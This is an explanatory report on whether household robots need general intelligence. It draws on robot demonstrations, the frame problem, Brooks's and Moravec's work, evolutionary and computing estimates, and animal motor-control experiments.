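# Do household robots need general intelligence? The evidence from animals and machines

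## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

A household robot is a machine that does domestic work such as cleaning, tidying, laundry or cooking. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since the early 2000s, and several companies now train machines with arms to do other chores. None has shown that its robot can do the usual range of housework in whatever home it enters. Roboticists, AI researchers and commentators disagree about what is missing. Some think such a robot would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and reason across most kinds of problem at about human level. Others point to animals such as squirrels, which control their bodies better than any robot does but could not follow a recipe. Computers, by contrast, mastered formal reasoning sooner than the perception and movement that people find easy, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's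 paradox.

### One chore in six layers

Suppose a robot has to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen. *ACT-1* (2025), a post by the Californian start-up Sunday, describes the company's home robot, Memo, doing much of this. The company reports that Memo completed 68 interactions with 21 different objects, including wine glasses, and travelled more than 130 feet (about 40 metres) during the task. Sunday also took Memo to Airbnb rentals that were absent from its training data, where it picked up utensils and carried plates to the dishwasher. However, the company supplied a 3D map of each home and published no success rate.

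The chore involves at least six layers of ability, and animals have some of them.

- Balance and reaching. The robot must bring a hand to the far side of the table without toppling or knocking over a chair. Any animal with limbs solves problems of this kind all day.
- Grasping. Forks lie flat, and a wine glass breaks under a firm grip. Hereid (2022), in *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build*, treats this layer as a main obstacle, because contact is hard to model and harder to control, and robot hands lack the sense of force that people have. Monkeys and apes grasp well. A dog makes do with its mouth.
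- Recognising objects. The dishwasher may sit behind a cupboard door, and clear glass is difficult for cameras. Animals recognise a great many things, mostly things that they eat, flee from or climb.
- Ordering the steps. Scraps go in the bin before the plate goes in the rack, and the dishwasher door has to be open before both hands are full. Animals have this layer in part. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports the view of LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that many animals can plan down to the most basic actions and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot.
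- Understanding what the owner wants. "Clear up" may or may not cover the half-full bottle, and the hand-painted bowls may have to stay out of the machine. Dogs follow pointing and some words. No animal works out a household's rules on crockery.
- Noticing hazards. Animals are alert to falls, heat and teeth. A knife standing point-up in the cutlery basket endangers somebody else an hour later, and spotting that takes some idea of what other people will do.

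Researchers already test the upper layers separately. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of trial tasks for household robots, includes four open-ended jobs: preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying a room. The program controlling the robot receives a general request, camera images, readings from the robot's body and a record of the household's preferences, routines and storage places. It must infer the subtasks and finish each one without undoing the earlier ones.

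The layers affect one another, so the division is only a convenience. If an owner mentions that the glasses were her grandmother's, that should change how hard the robot grips them. But the division is still useful for interpreting demonstrations. In Sunday's case, people had set the job and provided the map, so the run is mostly evidence about reaching, grasping, recognition and following a practised order of steps. It shows little about whether Memo could have worked out what a stranger wanted.

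### Terms for control and learning

Motor control means turning a goal and incoming sensation into muscle or motor commands, moment by moment. It is hard partly because bodies have many *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways in which they can move. A human arm has seven between shoulder and wrist: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three in the forearm and wrist. A plate in the air has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. The arm therefore has one more than it needs to position the plate, so a person can hold a plate still while swinging the elbow. Whatever controls the arm also has to choose the elbow's position, and the fingers add about twenty more degrees of freedom.

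*Feedback control* means measuring the gap between the present state and the wanted one, correcting, and measuring again. In its simplest form the command is

u = k(x* − x),

where x* is the wanted position of the hand, x is the measured position, and k sets how strongly the controller corrects. When a glass begins to slip, the same loop applied to grip force tightens the fingers before the glass falls. The measurements always arrive a little late, so a controller with a large k will overshoot and shake.

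A *policy* is the learned function that maps what a robot senses and its goal to its next action. It can be written as a = π(o, g), where o is the observations, g is the goal and a is the action. In most recent robots, the policy is a neural network. A network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements is called a vision-language-action model. Engineers train the policy on recorded examples, many of which come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Sunday instead collects examples from people wearing gloves that match the geometry and sensors of its robot Memo's hand.

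Some demonstrations also use teleoperation, and the intelligence on show is then the operator's. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or confined to very specific paths and chores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts a robot as autonomous only if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. In this report, housework means autonomous housework.

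*Transfer* is success with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data. A *zero-shot* test is one without any training on the item in question, so the term is of little use unless the report names that item. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) gives a zero-shot success rate of 99.1% over 785 attempts at folding laundry. The homes were new to the robot, but the company had trained the model to fold laundry. Sunday states that the test covered nine types of garment, excluded socks and underwear, and involved no further training in the home. It proposes that everyone who reports a success rate should also report the range of conditions it covers and the "adaptation cost", which is the extra data, demonstrations or engineering that each new site requires. These are a company's figures about its own product, but the proposed reporting rule is a good one.

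### Narrow, broad and general

*Narrow competence* is the ability to do one task, or a few tasks, reliably under conditions close to those the machine was trained or designed for. *Broad sensorimotor competence* is the ability to move and handle objects in many unfamiliar places and tasks, without human-level reasoning. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and reason across most kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability.

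A robot vacuum has narrow intelligence. It can handle floor plans its makers never saw, which counts as transfer, but its owners do some of the adapting. As Hereid points out, they learn to pick up cables and small furniture before it starts.

A robot arm bolted to a laundry table to fold towels is also narrow, and Sunday's folding experiments suggest how narrow such a machine can be. When the company trained a model on its own folding examples alone, with no pretraining (earlier training on large and varied data), the model succeeded in 96% of trials under the conditions of those examples and in 14% with unfamiliar surroundings, garments and arrangements. Each figure is based on 50 trials. The laundry robot that Sunday eventually reported on falls between the definitions because it does one task in many homes. Much of the argument about "general" robots comes from people who are thinking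 only of the range of places a robot can work in or only of the range of tasks it can do.

A cat is the usual example of broad competence without general intelligence. *Knowledge is Cheap. Intelligence isn't*, an essay on LeCun's ideas, describes a cat that judges a jump from couch to bookshelf, notices that the paperbacks on the shelf might shift, and finds another way up. The scene is an illustration rather than an experiment, but most cat owners will recognise it. The cat meets only half of the definition, because it moves very well in unfamiliar places but is poor at handling objects, which is most of the work of loading a dishwasher.

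A person in an unfamiliar kitchen has both broad sensorimotor competence and general intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak turned this case into what is now called the coffee test. As Digital Trends describes it, a machine must enter a random American home, find the coffee machine, add water, find a mug and brew a coffee by pushing the right buttons. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's commentary, dates the idea to 2007 and reports it as a prediction that robots would never manage to make the coffee. Assembly Magazine has a milder version, in which Wozniak challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup.

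Those versions differ greatly in difficulty. An engineer could photograph Wozniak's kitchen, buy the same coffee machine and train a robot on it for months, but could do none of that for a random home. Sunday's ACT-1 can work a standard consumer espresso machine, including tamping the coffee and locking the filter holder in place, after training on that task. The robot in the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* makes coffee in a busy kitchen, which tests how well it copes with disturbance. In Wozniak's harder version, both the kitchen and the machine are unfamiliar to the robot.

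Digital Trends treats the coffee test as a measure of AGI, arguing that it requires a generalised, multi-purpose intelligence. The test is a fair one for a home robot, but using it to measure AGI seems doubtful. People who pass it have general intelligence, but they also have hands, eyes and years of practice in kitchens, and we can't tell from their success which of these they needed. A robot trained on data from ten thousand kitchens might pass and still be unable to plan a holiday.

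Researchers also have not agreed on what would qualify as AGI, according to *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), and definitions differ on whether physical work counts. LeCun objects to the term itself. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that human intelligence is specialised, shaped by what helped the species to survive, and offers as proof the $30 gadget that beats its owner at chess. His objection does not rule out the definition above, which requires only the ability to handle about the same range of problems as humans and does not assume that this range covers every possible problem.

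### Three questions that people run together

Does housework require AGI? Would AGI be enough for housework? Which of the two will come first? These questions are related, but a yes to one does not settle the others. Let H be the date of the first robot that can do ordinary housework in an arbitrary home, and G the date of the first AGI. If housework requires AGI, then H ≥ G, and good home robots cannot come first. If AGI is enough, then H ≤ G + d, where d is the time it takes to design, build and test suitable bodies once the intelligence exists. If neither holds, the dates can fall in any order. Showing that housework does not require AGI would also leave the order open, since AGI might still arrive sooner.

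Whether AGI would be enough depends first on the definition. If AGI includes physical work, the answer is yes by definition. If it is purely cognitive, the question is empirical and mostly concerns d. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI, with perfectly realistic simulations and the best learning algorithm for today's hardware, could not make robots do everything that people do, because the hardware sets hard limits. Such an AI might design better hands, but somebody would still have to manufacture and test them, which would make d longer. *Robot-Use Agents* gives a reason why d might be short. Engineers now mostly fit a separate model to each type of robot. If language models can control robots competently, they can use any robot with an internet connection as a tool, and robotic ability could rise faster than people have expected.

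The converse claim, that AGI requires a body, is often confused with these. In Farsight's *Embodying Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Josh Bongard argues that an AI cannot understand cause and effect very well unless it can push against the world and have the world push back. *Embodiment is Indispensable for AGI*, a forum post, makes both claims: "Robotics is an AGI problem, but more importantly, AGI is a robotics problem". The two claims need separate support. If Bongard is right, some kind of embodied learning has to come before AGI, but the body could be too clumsy for housework. His view gives no reason to think that a good domestic robot needs human-level reasoning.

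Informed people have already been surprised about the order of arrival. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a graded set of household challenges in September 2025, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging a dress shirt. According to the magazine, robots beat his test within months. Completing a published list of challenges falls short of working in any home, so this is evidence about the pace of progress more than about when H will be achieved.

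### Three positions

*Why ‘home robots’ are a lot further away than you think* (2022), by the journalist Tristan Greene in The Next Web, bluntly states the view that housework requires AGI. A robot that could change a light bulb in any random home or workplace, he wrote, "would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is also known as human-level AI". He reasoned that changing the same bulb a million times is a good job for a modern robot, but changing a million bulbs in all sorts of fittings and rooms is a job for people, because no existing AI can deal with the variety.

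The contrast does show that the robot needs breadth, but Greene gives no argument for moving from breadth to human-level intelligence. A machine might handle every lamp and ladder in the country and be unable to do anything else. In Greene's favour, "any home" includes the lamp above a stairwell and the fitting with bare wires, where a person stops and thinks. But it also includes jobs at which most people give up and call an electrician, so the claim cannot be tested until someone says how many homes "any" covers and how many failures it allows. Sunday similarly calls home robotics "a practical test of embodied general intelligence", but by the definitions above, the company measured something closer to sensorimotor breadth within one chore.

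Hereid, an engineer at Ohio State University, comes closest to the view that a collection of narrow skills is enough. "A solution to task complexity is to build special-purpose robots", he writes, citing vacuum cleaners and kitchen robots. He expects many more such devices soon, but general-purpose home robots only after a long wait. He does not claim that the devices together would do all the housework. The difficulty with that stronger claim is that narrow machines leave tasks between them, which people currently do. In the opening example, the dishwasher is already an excellent special-purpose robot of a sort, but someone still has to carry things to it.

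One way around this is to put many separately trained skills into a single body. The robot then needs a planning layer again to choose and order the skills, and its body has to suit all of them. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, builders of humanoid robots believe their machines must get closer to human-level dexterity (skill in fine manipulation, especially with independently moving fingers) before they make sense.

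Among well-known researchers, LeCun comes closest to the view that broad sensorimotor competence is enough. He wants the field to aim for what he calls advanced machine intelligence, the kind found in animals and people: "Not necessarily human-level, because even nonhuman animals are really smart." He thinks current AI falls well short of it in understanding the physical world and in planning. LeCun is an imperfect representative of the view because he treats planning as central to animal intelligence, while broad sensorimotor competence as defined here could include little of it. He also doesn't say outright that a machine with an animal's intelligence could keep house.

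He has used the dishwasher as an example himself. In 2023, before Sunday's demonstration, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes, according to a CNBC report relayed by Citi Newsroom. He concluded that the field was missing something big that it needed to reach even a dog's intelligence. But dogs can't load dishwashers, and a ten-year-old has hands, language and a good part of an adult's reasoning, so the example would support Greene's argument just as well.

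## Theoretical arguments on whether housework needs general intelligence

Greene went straight from the variety of light fittings to human-level intelligence. A defender can fill in the step he left out:

1. Homes keep presenting situations that nobody foresaw, and there is no end to them.
2. Only general intelligence can handle an endless supply of unforeseen situations.
3. So a robot that does housework in any home needs general intelligence.

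The conclusion follows from the premises if "handle" means the same thing throughout. Everyday experience, such as cooking in a rented flat, supports something like the first premise. The second premise needs more support, and the best comes from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI.

### The midnight snack

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) asks how he gets himself a midnight snack. He suspects that there is turkey, mayonnaise and beer in the fridge and bread in the breadbox, so he plans to fetch them, find a knife, a plate and a glass, and make a sandwich. The plan works only because he knows many things he never consciously thinks about. He knows, for example, that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate to his chair, that he cannot spread mayonnaise with the hand that is holding the jar, and that beer poured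 into the glass is no longer in the bottle. Dennett thinks that people know trillions of such facts, and that nobody stores them as a list of sentences.

Besides storing facts, the agent has to find the few that matter while there is still time to act on them. Dennett illustrates this with three imaginary robots that must each rescue a spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out and brings the bomb with it. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, but the bomb explodes while it is still working out how often the wheels will turn. Their last robot sorts the implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

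AI researchers first met the problem in a narrower form. They described the world in logical sentences and had a program deduce what each action would change. The program also needed sentences about what stays the same, called frame axioms, such as "if the plate is blue before I move it, it is blue afterwards." With m types of action and n features of the world, that takes roughly m × n sentences, so a kitchen with 100 actions and 1,000 features would need about 100,000. One shortcut was to assume that an action changes only what its description lists. Dennett points out that under this rule, if he carried a plate of turkey to the table, the program would conclude that the turkey was still in the kitchen.

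John McCarthy, who coined the term "frame problem" with Patrick Hayes, thought this narrow version was more or less solved by the mid-1980s. In a draft reply, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (McCarthy, 1985), he credits the solution to non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, learning that a rowing boat has no oars overturns the conclusion that it can be rowed. He preferred the name "prediction problem" for Dennett's wider problem.

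Robots with learned policies have no frame axioms. The policy receives new camera images as the robot works, so nobody has to tell it that the plate is still blue. But the wider problem remains that almost any fact could turn out to matter to making a sandwich. Dennett would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty, and he thinks a snack-making robot ought to be "surprised" by mayonnaise that has set like concrete or a glass glued to the shelf. Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, quote McCarthy making the same point about common sense, that the known facts are incomplete and nothing limits in advance which of them are relevant. If kitchens are like this, an agent that can always use the right knowledge in time is not far from having general intelligence.

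A robot might instead rely on routines. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving machines a stock of stereotyped situations, each with expectations about what normally happens in it. Dennett grants that such systems work well when events match those expectations. When events don't, he compares the systems to insects whose hard-wired habits have failed them, and a designer has to patch them. People use routines too, but they can fall back on a deeper understanding. Sunday's laundry model without pretraining had the same weakness as these systems, even though it had learned its routine from examples.

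### Novelty at an acceptable rate of failure

Dennett doesn't conclude that a snack-making machine needs a human mind. He leaves open whether a well-integrated set of routines would be enough for his own more "mindless" activities. He also thinks human planning is sloppy. People carry a piano halfway upstairs before they meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that they mostly stay out of trouble by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and by checking their progress often. A robot can also check its progress often, but recalling the right story at the right moment still looks like general intelligence.

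No two kitchens contain the same clutter, so the premise about endless novelty is true of details, but most of that variety doesn't change what the robot should do. It should wash a mug the same way whatever is printed on it. Nobody has measured how much of the variety does change the right action. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) criticizes "puzzlitis", his name for the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case available. He argues that designing for such cases makes systems more complex and therefore less reliable in ordinary ones. The glued glass is an obscure case of this sort, and so is the poisoned turkey, which most people would fail to recognize as dangerous.

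Animals are more direct evidence against the claim that only general intelligence can deal with novelty, because they deal with some of it. Sloman and colleagues note that certain species learn to solve problems that none of their ancestors could have met, including problems in human homes. They cite Betty, a New Caledonian crow that made hooks out of wire. A crow has nothing like general intelligence as defined here. But animals also fail often. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, remarks that streetlights can trap moths and that insects routinely take lethal risks. A species can survive these losses, but a robot that made mistakes with hot oil at anything like the same rate would be too dangerous to have in a home. The crow is therefore evidence that flexible problem-solving exists well below the human level, but not that this much is enough for a kitchen.

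A robot can also stop and ask for help, which a moth cannot. If it did 30 small chores a day and could not work out one in every hundred, it would need help about twice a week. The owner would supply the general intelligence for those chores, so housework could sometimes require general intelligence without the robot needing to have it.

How well this works depends partly on the customer's patience. Moravec describes buyers of industrial mobile robots who rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, wandered off or fell downstairs. Customers forgave a misstep only if the robot had gone six months without one. At 30 chores a day, that is about 5,400 chores. A robot that asks a sensible question is better than one stuck in a corner, but an owner who comes home to a stopped robot and unwashed dishes may not care much about the difference.

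The robot also has to know when to ask for help. If a glass will not lift off the shelf, the robot can detect the problem with a force sensor and an estimate of how much glasses weigh. Other hazards give no such signal. Bleach and acidic descaler, for example, are both ordinary bathroom products, but they are dangerous when used together. An engineer can write a rule against combining them, but Dennett's problem remains because no one has a complete list of the rules a home requires.

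I think the argument that housework needs general intelligence holds only in a weaker form. A robot that worked in every home, with nobody to ask, and had as few accidents as a careful adult would need something close to an adult's knowledge of what can go wrong in a house. It still wouldn't need every human intellectual ability, such as proving theorems. The case for human-level reasoning weakens further as buyers accept robots that work in fewer homes, need more help or have more accidents.

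### The argument from animals

People on the other side of the debate reason like this:

1. Many animals with modest cognition control their bodies well in unfamiliar places.
2. A household robot faces the same control problem.
3. So controlling a household robot does not require general intelligence.

Sloman and colleagues give good support for the first premise. Animals build nests, pick berries, jump accurately and catch fleeing prey without human language and with little sign of human-like thought. Some hunt in the dark or leap through treetops, which people cannot do. These skills do not require a language for communicating with others, and mastering them does not produce one.

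The same authors would dispute the word "modest". They suspect that many of these animals use internal representations with a good deal of structure. They hypothesise that seeing, handling and building three-dimensional things takes far more computation than researchers had recognised. They call a species "deeply embodied" if everything it knows about its surroundings consists of links between sensory and motor signals, and they think that most invertebrates and possibly all fish are like this. Other animals may also store facts about the world in a form that doesn't depend on how they sensed them, for example that one block is resting on another. The *Portia* spider may be one of these animals. After scanning its surroundings, it sometimes takes a roundabout route to its prey, through places it could not see from the start and with the prey out of sight for part of the way. The authors say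 this suggests, but does not prove, that the spider has an internal map.

If they are right, the animals that are best at handling objects have more than reflexes. They understand a fair amount about shapes, materials and causes, and a robot might need to as well. This understanding is still much less than general intelligence, so the conclusion about control holds.

The second premise is weaker, because animals do not do housework on spoken instruction. A squirrel has few goals, and they are its own. A robot's owner gives it a goal in words, such as "put out the good plates, but not the wedding ones". Animals are evidence that a small brain can choose good movements once the goal is fixed, but they give no evidence about how to turn such an instruction into a goal. They also rarely handle anything like a stack of wet glasses or have to meet someone else's standard of tidiness. To support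 a conclusion about housework, the animal argument needs the further assumption that a machine could also manage the instructions, preferences and hazards without general intelligence.

### Brooks's insects

Brooks tried to build machines modeled on animals, and one of them did a chore. He based this approach on the history of life. He dated single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Because moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, he concluded that they were the hard part and that language and reason were "rather simple" once they were in place. He admits that the same dates could instead mean that progress sped up because symbols had emerged, but he replies that mobile robots built around symbols worked worse than his.

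Brooks's robots ran on what he called the subsumption architecture, which consists of layers of small programs that each connect sensors to motors. A higher layer can briefly override a lower one. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while the next makes it wander. No single program builds a model of the room and plans from it. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot should look again instead of consulting a stored description. He developed the case against such descriptions in *Intelligence without representation* (1991).

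Herbert, the robot that did the chore, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, and a laser system that measured depth up to about 12 feet ahead. The programs that produced its behaviour sent no messages to one another. When the laser program found something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until the arm lined up with the object. The arm programs monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its two fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

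Herbert did a kind of clearing up with no plan and almost no memory, and it worked on a variety of cluttered desks. But its builders had chosen its one goal, and the design gave people no way to make requests, for example to leave a can they hadn't finished.

Brooks anticipated objections of the form "but it can't do X". He replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it is less help to someone who wants X done, and in housework X includes finishing a twenty-step job in the right order.

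Moravec makes roughly that criticism in his encyclopaedia article *robotics* (2003). He accepts that many insects seem to work in Brooks's way, but says that brief sensor errors make the resulting behaviour erratic, and so unsuitable for larger and more dangerous machines. He adds that the method gives no direct way to specify the long, complex sequences of actions he expects home robots to need. He does give Brooks credit for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by a company Brooks co-founded. It covers a room by combining a few simple behaviours, such as spiralling over open floor and backing away from drops. Sloman and colleagues object for a different reason: they think work inspired by Brooks leaves out knowledge of objects as such, and that without that knowledge there might not even be nest-building birds.

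Brooks conceded part of this. In 1990 he listed as unsolved the problem of getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, and *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* admits that nothing built by then had come close to what many people hoped for. Herbert and the Roomba are good evidence that a useful chore can need very little cognition, but poor evidence about housework as a whole, because their designers had removed the parts of the task that involve long sequences or other people's wishes.

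### Moravec's paradox, from Moravec

Brooks and Moravec agree that perceiving and moving are harder than they look. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found this out. By 1965, pure reasoning programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, performing worse than a six-month-old child.

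His explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. Walking across a room looks easy because everyone can do it. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. They fail to notice this because they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers came along.

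Moravec then used animals as a scale for robots. He thought computing power would determine how fast robots improved, and he measured it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The scale below combines computing figures from his 2000 essay with an example from his 1991 essay, in which a robot bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff in an owner's kitchen.

| Animal | Computing power (MIPS) | What the robot can do about its elbow |
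|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Nothing. The owner moves it elsewhere or asks the manufacturer for a fix |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from repeated knocks to use the other hand |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses in simulation and avoids the knocks before it starts cooking |
| Human | 100 million | Can also reason about the task in abstract terms |

In 1991 Moravec expected machines at the reptile level to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In 2000 he wrote that "sufficiently useful robots don't need full human-scale brainpower". So he thought that housework, or much of it, does not require general intelligence. But his lizard-level robot would need a separate program for each chore and would handle only the contingencies that its current program covered. Human programmers would have to foresee those contingencies, an ability that Dennett found very hard to put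 into a machine.

Moravec also placed an understanding of owners at the monkey level. The robot's simulator would include the name, value and proper place of each object, and people's beliefs and preferences. If asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners. Monkeys may have the computing power for this, but they don't know where household objects belong. Moravec expected thousands of programmers to build the simulator, so his comparison with monkeys applies to the robot's computing power and not to its knowledge.

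His dates were also wrong. In 2000 he suggested that the first broadly competent robots might arrive by 2010. Computing power grew well past his figure for a lizard, but the robots did not arrive. This is evidence against the idea that the main thing missing was a big enough computer, but it leaves open whether the missing part was reasoning, training data, good hands or something else.

### What evolution could have stored

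Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, that a skill's age alone can't explain the paradox. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He therefore proposes that a skill should be hard to automate if it is old and being better at it greatly improved survival and reproduction. Movement meets both conditions. Communication was under less evolutionary pressure, because communicating better is of little use to an animal whose neighbours communicate badly.

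Erdil also argues that the human genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse, or connection between nerve cells, in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so recording their strengths would take 100 terabytes if each needed only one byte. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil puts the figure at 400 megabytes, but with either number the synapse data would be more than 100,000 times too big for the genome. He concludes that evolution could use genes to specify only general features, such as the brain's layout, its learning process and some basic instincts, and that the individual learns the rest.

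The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same limit in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) but gives innate wiring a much larger role. A genome too small to list the connections can still hold rules for making them. The one-line rule "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" can wire up a million cells. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that evolution shaped through such rules, and that clever learning during the animal's life explains less of it than AI researchers tend to assume.

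Newborn animals give Zador's view some support. Sloman and colleagues point out that a deer can walk to its mother within hours or even minutes of birth and run with the herd soon afterwards. It has had no time to learn this from experience. Other species, including humans, are born almost helpless but develop more flexible skills, which fits Erdil's view. Sloman and colleagues propose a middle category, in which an animal is born with the ability to acquire a class of skills and its surroundings determine which ones it develops. This seems the most plausible account of hand skills, though the genome count cannot establish it.

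If Erdil is right, engineers building a robot need a better learning process, or enough data to make up for a worse one. If Zador is right, they also need to give the robot a good starting structure, perhaps through pretraining. Under either view, skilled movement does not depend on general reasoning.

### A bee and a person, in operations per second

Erdil has a simple rule for estimating how much computing a brain does. Let S be the number of synapses and f the average number of times each one fires per second. Treating each firing as one arithmetic operation, the total is

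C = S × f.

Erdil puts f between 1 and 100. For a person, S is 10¹⁴, so C is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. He compares this with one H100, a chip used in AI data centres.

A honeybee's brain has roughly a million neurons. Erdil's figures for the human brain, 100 trillion synapses and 100 billion neurons, give an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron. If bee neurons have the same average, a bee has about 10⁹ synapses, C lies between 10⁹ and 10¹¹, and a human brain does about 100,000 times as much computing as a bee's. This assumption could be wrong by several times.

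Moravec reached similar figures by a different method. The retina makes about 10 million detections per second, ten for each of a million image regions. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions per detection, so imitating the retina takes over 1,000 MIPS, or 10⁹ instructions per second. Scaling up to a whole human brain gave him 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the bottom of Erdil's range. He called this a "risky extrapolation", with reason, since his 1991 essay had put the total ten times lower. He thought that 1999 home computers, which fell short of the retina, already matched an insect's nervous system.

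An ordinary laptop today can do more than 10¹¹ operations per second, enough by this measure to match a bee's brain, but the bee's program isn't available to run on it. The measure includes only the number of operations, not which ones they are, how the animal came to have them, or how much work its body does. Sloman and colleagues mention the compliant wrist, a robot joint with some give in it, as a mechanical part that reduces the computing needed. A synapse may also do more or less than one operation when it fires. Erdil himself doesn't think computing power explains the difference between brains and AI systems. Since leading AI systems already use as much computing as the brain and far more data, he infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, particularly perception and movement.

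The calculation therefore cannot show where housework falls on the scale from a bee's intelligence to a person's. It shows how little computing power a capable body can run on, if a bee's body counts as capable, so a lack of raw computing power is unlikely to be why a robot is clumsy.

### Hard to build, or in need of reasoning

Some of these arguments rest on Moravec's paradox, a pattern that may be partly an illusion. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plot the results. Researchers have instead discussed the tasks that interest them. They tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because they are boring, and tasks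 that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because work on them is unproductive.

Suppose that of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people and 100 are hard only for machines. A task's difficulty for people then doesn't help predict its difficulty for machines, because half the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, and so are half the tasks that are easy for people. If we discard the first two groups as uninteresting, every remaining task that is hard for one is easy for the other, and the paradox appears to hold without exception. Narayanan's point is that no one knows how real tasks divide among the four groups.

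He also doubts the evolutionary story. Programs that reason have done well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and badly where they need common sense. He suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. If so, the contrast between easy reasoning and hard movement is too simple. But reasoning could depend on sensorimotor knowledge without sensorimotor skill depending on reasoning. Squirrels, for example, seem to have plenty of sensorimotor skill.

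Narayanan's criticism weakens Moravec's paradox more as a forecast than as a description of the past. Robots did take hours to pick up blocks while programs played good games of checkers, but it does not follow that the same tasks will stay hard. Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that they will in robotics. His example is computer vision, which people cited as an instance of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects.

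Vision also shows most clearly that a task can be hard to engineer without needing general intelligence, a distinction that both sides of the housework debate tend to blur. Recognising a cup in a photograph was hard to engineer for about forty years. The networks that eventually did it could label the cup but could not have said what to do with it, so they lacked the human-like understanding of the world that the task might naturally have seemed to require. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that a task needs general reasoning, and the long wait for a robot that can load a dishwasher supports Greene's position less than it seems to. Other requests are physically easy but hard in a different way. To follow "Throw out whatever has gone off, but check with me about the cheese", a robot needs little skill with its arm, but it needs judgement about food and about the person speaking.

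## Experiments on how nervous systems control movement

Physiologists can test directly whether a movement depends on reasoning by cutting, cooling, numbing or silencing part of an animal's nervous system and recording what the animal can still do. A movement that survives the loss of a structure does not need that structure. If a movement disappears, that is weaker evidence that it depends on reasoning, because the missing part may have contributed a sensation, a memory or a direct connection to the muscles rather than a decision.

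The cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, matters most here because human reasoning depends heavily on it. If an animal can do a task without a cortex, it is hard to argue that the task requires general intelligence.

### Limbs cut off from the brain

In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman tested spinal frogs, whose spinal cords had been surgically separated from their brains. When they irritated the skin near the end of a foreleg, electrically or with a chemical, the hind leg came up and wiped the spot. The frog first brought the hind leg to an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the foreleg was. It then straightened every joint except the hip, whose angle depended on the foreleg's position. The spinal cord was therefore using the position of the foreleg to aim the hind leg.

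Other experimenters found that spinal frogs can wipe almost any part of their body and legs. The frogs also use the leg's redundant degrees of freedom, the kind that let a person swing an elbow while holding a plate still.

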